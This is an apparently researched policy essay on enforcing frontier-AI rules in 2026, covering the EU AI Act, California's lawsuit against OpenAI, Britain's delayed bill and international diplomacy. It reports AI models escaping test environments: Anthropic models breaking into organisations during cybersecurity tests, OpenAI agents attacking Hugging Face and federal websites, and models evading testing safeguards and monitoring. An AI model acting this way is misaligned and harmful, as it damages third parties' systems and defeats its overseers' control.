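Makers of the most advanced models had to notify the Commission and manage systemic risks from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission says that these dialogues remain its first choice and that most of the relevant providers have signed the code.

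Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still comply with the AI Act.

Companies also seem readier to sign a voluntary code when a statute backs it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), more than 180 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content by the time the labelling duty began. But many of them are probably smaller than the companies that signed in Seoul, and labelling content costs much less than delaying a model.

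The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, written by a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August; other accounts give 29 August. In one set, the Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

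The example of those 30 companies suggests that law alone does not secure compliance. The summary had been compulsory for new models for a year, and it is a modest document compared with a safety framework. The companies ignored this legal duty while nobody could fine them, much as eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had failed to publish a framework. The difference is that the AI Office could now demand an answer from the 30 companies.

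The Commission faced a harder case in the summer, when Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during cybersecurity tests and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, Reuters reported (Foo, 2026). They later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought these were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

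On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, to discuss models escaping control. In November the Commission sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

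The Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover an agent being tested inside a laboratory, even if it escapes.

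Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who gave a different reading. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested instead treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's article on the riskiest models partly supports this, because it covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it.

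Each argument has a weakness. Under the first, a company's legal duties begin when its precautions fail, which is too late for a law about precautions. The second needs a reason why the research exemption does not cancel a duty that applies during research. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but legislators probably had planned trials in mind, and both companies meant to keep their tests contained.

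OpenAI could also cite the timing in its defense. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission had no power to fine anyone. The case may therefore end with an order or promises, without a large penalty.

If the companies win the argument over the research exemption, the EU's law will not cover the setting in which the most serious incidents so far occurred. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids this gap because it covers developers once they start training a frontier model and requires them to manage risks from models they use only internally. California's rules are looser than the EU's in most respects, but they apply earlier in a model's development.

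### Access to models

Before August 2026, European officials had to ask for access to a model, as British officials still do. When the Commission was pressing for access to Anthropic's Mythos, a Commission spokesperson said it would ensure it got access "if needed" once its powers began, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*).

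This is mixed evidence that the law changed a company's conduct. The contrast with Anthropic's decision that month to launch Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute suggests that it did. But Agence Europe had reported in June, before the powers existed, that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. The Next Web noted that nobody had explained what kind of access ENISA had, or what would happen if it found a serious problem.

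A regulation that took effect on 10 August, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, gives the Commission a procedure for the next step. It covers how developers must open a model to the Commission's evaluators, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can respond before any fine. If an evaluation found problems, the Commission could order changes, whereas the British institute could only publish its findings or pass them to ministers.

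### California's case against OpenAI

The Midas Project, the watchdog that had criticised companies over the Seoul pledge, has twice questioned whether OpenAI complies with Senate Bill 53. In February 2026 it accused the company of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. In September the group said OpenAI might have broken the law again when it released its Astra models. It told Fortune that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

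The complaints show what a statute changes. In 2025 the Midas Project could only publish a critical report about broken Seoul promises. Under Senate Bill 53, it can now describe the same kind of failure as a legal violation that carries a financial penalty, although only the attorney general can sue.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating the Hugging Face attack when he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of a wider inquiry into its security incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents also interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of two American federal agencies, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The company said it had strengthened its safeguards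 and looked forward to giving the state information.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without enough safeguards and monitoring, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceptive claims about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) lists claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. California had laws against both long before it had a law on frontier AI.

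Older law has some advantages over Senate Bill 53. The bill provides for a fine but gives the state no way to halt unsafe testing, while a court that finds a public nuisance can order the company to end it. The older laws also do not depend on whether the attack meets the narrow definition of a critical incident. But the state will have to persuade a judge that careless software testing is a public nuisance, and OpenAI can argue that the legislature had just regulated frontier developers and chose not to forbid what the company did. The state's claims are allegations, and a court may take years to rule on them.

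Bonta sued even though the state had a strong financial reason to be lenient. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and according to budget projections, that money is helping to turn a deficit of billions of dollars into a surplus.

OpenAI's attitude to the law changed before the suit. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53, which it had once opposed. It did so after its own models had escaped, so the incident explains the change better than anything in the statute does. The motive for its promises of better safeguards is also ambiguous, because OpenAI made them after a public embarrassment and while regulators in two jurisdictions were asking questions, and nobody can separate the two pressures.

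### Delays, federal pressure and small staffs

Governments can weaken a law after passing it, as the EU has done. Its rules on high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing, were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The harms that Amnesty International raised after the New Delhi summit largely involve high-risk systems, so people in Europe who face them will wait at least sixteen months longer for the law's protection.

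The postponement did not change the rules for general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained while the change was still under negotiation. The Omnibus also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. But a rule that lawmakers can postpone for over a year, weeks before it takes effect, is somewhat like a voluntary commitment, and companies that had prepared on time gained nothing by doing so.

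In the United States, the threat to state AI laws comes from the federal government. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one or a court could strike it down. The California Department of Justice counts three federal attempts to block state AI regulation, all of which it opposed.

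California's Senate Bill 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The state may also let companies follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own, if the federal standard is at least as strict. The White House's Joint Commitment of September 2026 is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary and has no penalties.

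EU enforcement also carries a diplomatic risk. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and the first two companies that the Commission may formally investigate under its new powers over frontier models are American. This is unsurprising because most frontier developers are American, but officials in Brussels know that a large fine could lead to a trade dispute.

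The EU's AI Office also has few staff for enforcement. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. When its powers began, the unit that would use them had 36 people, The Next Web reported, and Fortune (2026) said that the office was adding 38 more to monitor companies. If all 38 joined that unit, it would have 74. Pour Demain, a campaign group, recommends at least 160 by 2030. The unit must assess models from several of the richest companies in the world, which can offer its staff much higher salaries.

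Regulators with small staffs depend on what companies tell them. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which Pour Demain, two other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the law's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself, and to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The AI Office has the legal right to run its own evaluations, which no signatory of the Seoul pledge gave to anyone, but it needs engineers to run them.

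New York has partly addressed the money problem. From January 2027, large developers must pay a share of the new office's running costs, so its budget will not depend entirely on future legislators. They must also file a statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A company that does not file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for any of them.

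## Whether summits lead to law or delay it

Most of the AI laws now in force were under way before governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summits have influenced legislation mainly through the promises companies made at them. California legislators, for example, made developers publish the kind of safety framework that many had promised in Seoul. The main evidence offered that summits delay law is Britain, whose government promised a frontier AI bill in 2024, has not introduced it, and now wants international principles first. The diplomatic efforts of 2026, including a UN dialogue and a proposed G20 agreement, do not yet bind any developer.

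### Which laws came first

| Law or treaty | Progress before Bletchley | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposed in April 2021; in final negotiations | Political deal in December 2023, five weeks after Bletchley |
| China's rules for chatbots | In force since August 2023 | Labelling rules in 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A parliamentary subcommittee backed an early version in February 2023 | Passed in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit |
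| Council of Europe convention | Under negotiation | Opened for signature in September 2024 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Scott Wiener had filed an outline bill on AI safety in September 2023 | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No bill | Enacted after California's law, with similar rules |

When ministers met at Bletchley, the EU was still disputing what duties to impose on makers of the most capable AI models, and the summit did not settle the matter. About two weeks after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for those makers through codes of conduct. The European Parliament's negotiators insisted on legal duties and got them. The three governments' proposal was consistent with the declaration's pledge to pursue "risk-based policies", which a code of conduct can satisfy as well as a statute can.

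The Council of Europe's convention shows a summit's influence most explicitly. In the convention's explanatory report, the Council lists the Bletchley Declaration among the political statements that inspired the negotiators. But the convention has no duty aimed at frontier models, which were the declaration's main subject.

South Korean legislators wanted a general AI law before anyone proposed a summit in Seoul, and an early version dates from 2023. Parliament passed the law within months of the summit, and hosting may have helped the bill get priority. The earlier version makes South Korea a less convincing example of a summit leading to law.

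The EU's code of practice is a better example. Experts began drafting it a few months after the Seoul summit, and it shares three features with the companies' commitments there: a written framework, thresholds set in advance, and a duty to stop if the risks are unacceptable. The AI Act also tells the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages such codes. The Oxford memo's claim that the summits laid groundwork for the code is therefore fairly convincing. But both texts could also have taken these features from a policy that Anthropic published in September 2023, before any summit, and that the drafters of both knew.

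In California, the link between the summits and the law is the safety frameworks that companies adopted voluntarily. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, and nine more companies published one afterwards. Legislators then wrote in the findings of Senate Bill 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. They treated the voluntary practice as a reason to legislate, whereas critics of pledges fear that pledges will delay legislation.

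The bill would probably have contained frameworks even without the Seoul summit. Wiener's earlier Senate Bill 1047, introduced three months before the summit, already required safety protocols. The summit more likely weakened the opposition, because a company finds it harder to call a rule unworkable after publicly promising to follow it. But the same process may have limited what legislators asked for. Companies had been slow to keep their promise to halt dangerous models, and neither California nor New York made that promise law.

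### Britain's missing bill

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Britain had by then hosted one summit and co-hosted another, so the summits did not stop Labour from promising a law.

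The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described the government's work on a bill about the risks of frontier AI to public safety. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the new Trump administration. That October a witness told a UK parliamentary inquiry that the consultation on the bill had slipped into the new year, "if rumours are to be believed", according to the transcript.

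A year later, the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

Two parliamentary committees have tried to settle those questions for it. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a single AI regulator and a new law covering the whole supply chain. The committee was mostly concerned with harms that people already suffer. In the summary of *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it mentions sexualised deepfakes, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and the profiling of prisoners. It also complains that large developers can push legal liability onto the smaller organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations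 are often less able to prevent harm.

The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, criticised the government's wait-and-see approach, saying that in such a fast-moving industry, waiting means noticing growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* ("A call for an AI law from the British Parliament").

A second committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concentrated on frontier AI. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, starting with the lack of any definition of unacceptable harm. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company uses its own thresholds and decides whether it has met them. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants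 a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service.

This is the best evidence from Britain that summits can lead to law. The institute exists because of the Bletchley summit, and Sunak set it up instead of legislating. The committee based much of its case for legislation on what the institute cannot do. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

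The government has not accepted the argument. In its reply to the human rights committee, it did not commit to a bill, an oversight body or legal powers for the institute, and said it would keep the current framework under review, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) dates the reply to 20 November, six days after it was due. (The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, still complains that there had been no reply.)

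### The government's reasons for waiting

When MPs asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about an AI bill on 30 November, he said that governments should agree on common principles before Britain legislates further, and he gave no timetable.

Part of his reasoning is consistency. In Byrne's (2026) transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister says that his principles should start a conversation about global guardrails, because "then we are all talking the same language". Executives from Meta and Microsoft gave evidence to the human rights committee in February 2026, and Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies would also welcome more harmonised standards worldwide. Harmonised rules would save them money, but waiting for every major government to agree would delay regulation for some time.

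The government also thinks existing law already provides much of the regulation AI needs. According to evidence published by the UK Parliament, it holds that data protection, equality and human rights law apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and that the institute's knowledge of the models complements the work of regulators. This arrangement still doesn't cover models that are dangerous before anyone has bought them. Burnham admitted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the one relevant bill before Parliament, does not fully deal with the wider problem.

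A stronger argument for the government is that, as the business committee notes, most of the advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. But Google DeepMind is based in London, and Britain can set conditions for anyone who sells in the country, as the EU does for its own market.

The argument for agreeing principles first has a practical weakness. An international agreement on testing would need someone in each country with the legal right to test. Britain's institute doesn't have that right, so if Burnham gets his agreement in November 2027, Parliament will still have to pass the bill he has postponed. Drafting it now would do little harm to the negotiations, and other governments could copy whatever worked. The government could reply that a bill passed now might clash with the eventual agreement, but ministers could leave the technical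 details to regulations, which are easier to change.

Burnham's own evidence also makes a year's wait hard to defend. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He accepted that governments might need to start applying safeguards before the 2027 summit.

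The British case therefore supports the argument that summits delay law, but only for the most recent part of the delay. Burnham has given a future international agreement as his reason for not legislating now, which is close to what critics of summits predicted. The delay in the two years before that has more ordinary explanations, including disagreement inside the government and a wish to avoid a quarrel with Washington. The EU, California and South Korea all took part in or watched the same summits and passed laws without waiting for them. Summits therefore do more to give hesitant governments an excuse to wait than to hold back governments that want to act.

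### The diplomacy of 2026

In 2026 governments launched three international efforts on the risks of advanced AI and Britain proposed a fourth, all outside the summit series.

| Initiative | What governments have promised | Who is missing | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | To meet and discuss | No state by rule, as every UN member can take part | Whether it meets again |
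| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Nothing binding; leaders call for testing, shared standards and a possible institution | The United States, China, and every past host of an AI summit | Whether signatories put testing into their own laws |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | To exchange views and warn each other of serious incidents | All other countries | That talks took place, but probably not whether each side sent its warnings |
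| Manchester Compact, proposed for November 2027 | Nothing yet; Britain has published four principles | Any other government's agreement | Whether Britain publishes its proposed standards on time |

#### The UN Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegates discussed the UN scientific panel's findings under four headings: the opportunities and effects of AI, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights.

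The dialogue has the widest membership of the four efforts, and this changed what people discussed. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, said the lack of capacity to oversee AI is one of the least discussed divides, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. Speakers also said that developing countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting. Linda Bonyo, who heads a digital law organisation in Nairobi, objected that even well-meaning discussions of AI governance are held too often in Geneva, where the next AI summit will also take place.

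ITU, the UN agency that coordinated the preparations, reported opinions but no commitments from the meeting. Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who co-chaired the discussion of safety, said effective governance was "not uniformity" but the ability to connect different approaches through shared standards and evidence. A forum for nearly 200 governments could hardly aim for more at its first meeting, but the aim is so broad that no country can fail to meet it.

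#### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal that goes further than any summit declaration. The signatories point out that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real systems. They want companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

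The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Britain, South Korea, France and India, which have hosted all the AI summits so far, are not on the list, nor is Switzerland, the next host. The United States, China and Japan are also absent. More leaders can still sign, but *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported the day after the launch that Britain had not.

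Its wording is also weaker than it first appears, because the leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing, but none of them promises a law requiring it. Most of the European signatories already have the AI Act. For Australia, Canada or Kenya, the most convincing follow-up would be a law requiring independent tests before a frontier model goes on sale, and anyone could check whether they had passed one. Few frontier developers are based in the signatory countries, so such laws would work mainly by controlling access to those countries' markets.

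#### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China, the two most important countries in AI, chose to deal with each other directly. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September. At the summit between Trump and Xi, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange would take place by November, according to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*.

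Trump and Xi did not sign a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was more ambitious in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He and Trump may both be right, because officials can share a testing method without sharing a model. But the most useful tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons contain dangerous knowledge, so neither country is likely to share them.

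It is unclear how much happened in the dialogue that November. The Korea Times took the promised exchange to be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and farm exports. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety risks. Trump opposed global rules at the same gathering. Three days earlier, Trump's government had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad.

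AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent counted the leaders' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions among the trip's main achievements. Outsiders could not check whether the agreement was being followed, because an operation leaves evidence of what was hit but little evidence of whether a person chose the target or merely approved a machine's choice.

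The incident channel is more practical, because both governments benefit from knowing that a strange attack was an accident. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test. Washington would have to learn about it from the company, decide that it was serious, and choose to tell Beijing. Washington could fail at any of these steps without breaking a written rule.

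Nuclear diplomacy has a model for fixing this. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that legally obliges states that join to give notice of any accident that could spread significant radiation across a border. The notice must include details such as the time, place and nature of the release. The duty also covers countries that a private line between Washington and Moscow would have left out.

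#### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a compact on AI in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four principles. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside developers' laboratories.

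The G20 is a better place to negotiate the compact than its reputation suggests, because it includes the United States, China and the EU, and therefore nearly all the governments with authority over frontier developers. But it has no treaty or permanent secretariat, and its leaders issue joint texts by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken the compact or refuse it. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("A 'coalition of the willing' for AI"), a Greek summary of a Politico report, says that few people know what form the compact will take. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that it would need something like a coalition of the willing. According to the same report, little visible progress is likely when Burnham takes over the G20 presidency in Miami in mid-December 2026, with private talks to follow.

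According to that report, Burnham hopes to copy Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. This is the best precedent for a summit leading to law. In London in April 2009, G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board to track financial reforms. Later that year they promised to move standard derivatives trades through clearing houses, firms that stand between buyer and seller, by the end of 2012. Many countries were late, but the United States passed a law in 2010 and the EU did in 2012. The board's progress reports publicly showed which countries were behind.

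None of those promises was legally binding, but they had deadlines and a body to track progress. The financial reforms moved quickly because every member already had regulators with power over banks. Most G20 members have no equivalent authority for frontier AI, which is another reason to doubt Britain's preferred order.

Britain's first deadline is close, with the AI Security Institute's proposed standards due before the Miami meeting. If those standards include measurable limits, other governments will have something specific to accept or reject, which they never had after the Seoul summit.

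### What a binding agreement would need

A treaty on frontier AI would need a threshold that triggers a duty, a way to check compliance, and a penalty for breaking the rules. The summit texts and the four efforts of 2026 do not yet contain any of these in a form that binds a government.

Since computing power is easy to check but a poor measure of danger, a workable agreement would probably use it only to decide which models need testing. If the agreed limit were 10²⁶ operations, a developer planning to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ would have to notify its government and allow tests. If the tests showed, for example, that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer would have to hold it back until its safeguards worked. The Call for Control mentions capability thresholds but does not define one.

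Under an inspection system, national officials could do most of the testing while an international body checked their work, much as the IAEA verifies states' accounts of their nuclear material. Inspectors would need a legal right to see the model, the test results and records of the computing power used in training. Governments that do not trust each other could begin with large data centres, which Belfield argues are hard to hide, and leave access to the models themselves for later. This would still be difficult for Trump, who does not want to open American AI to China, and probably for Xi. The Manchester principle on independent experts comes closest to inspection, but a company could refuse unless a law required it to comply.

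A developer that released a dangerous model could face a ban, a recall or a large fine at home. Its government would also need to face a penalty for allowing the release, or it could protect a leading domestic company at other countries' expense. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and AI negotiators could do the same by limiting access to advanced chips or markets. Britain's business committee has proposed a new regulator to handle the domestic penalties, and is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027.

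An agreement would also have to keep up with the technology. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without asking every parliament to ratify a new treaty. An AI treaty could put its thresholds and tests in a technical annex and let members revise them the same way. Otherwise, a limit chosen in 2027 might be obsolete before enough countries had ratified it.

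Governments prefer weaker versions because such an agreement would limit their freedom. Trump's objection to foreign control would fully apply to it. A narrow agreement between the United States and China on one danger, such as models that help make biological weapons, would be easier to reach than a general one and would cover most frontier developers at once. Other countries could join later.

### Plans for Geneva

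The next AI summit takes place in Geneva in June 2027. The Swiss government published a broad outline of its plans in August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026), and its officials have been considering a more permanent structure for the summits.

These are still plans, and if Switzerland proposed a secretariat or a register of commitments, other governments would have to fund it and supply the information. A register could help quite quickly by showing which governments had put the tests they called for into law, and whether ministers had returned to the thresholds they left unfinished after Seoul. Switzerland is not a member of the G20, so if delegates in Geneva agree on a draft, Britain or another member would have to take it to Manchester.
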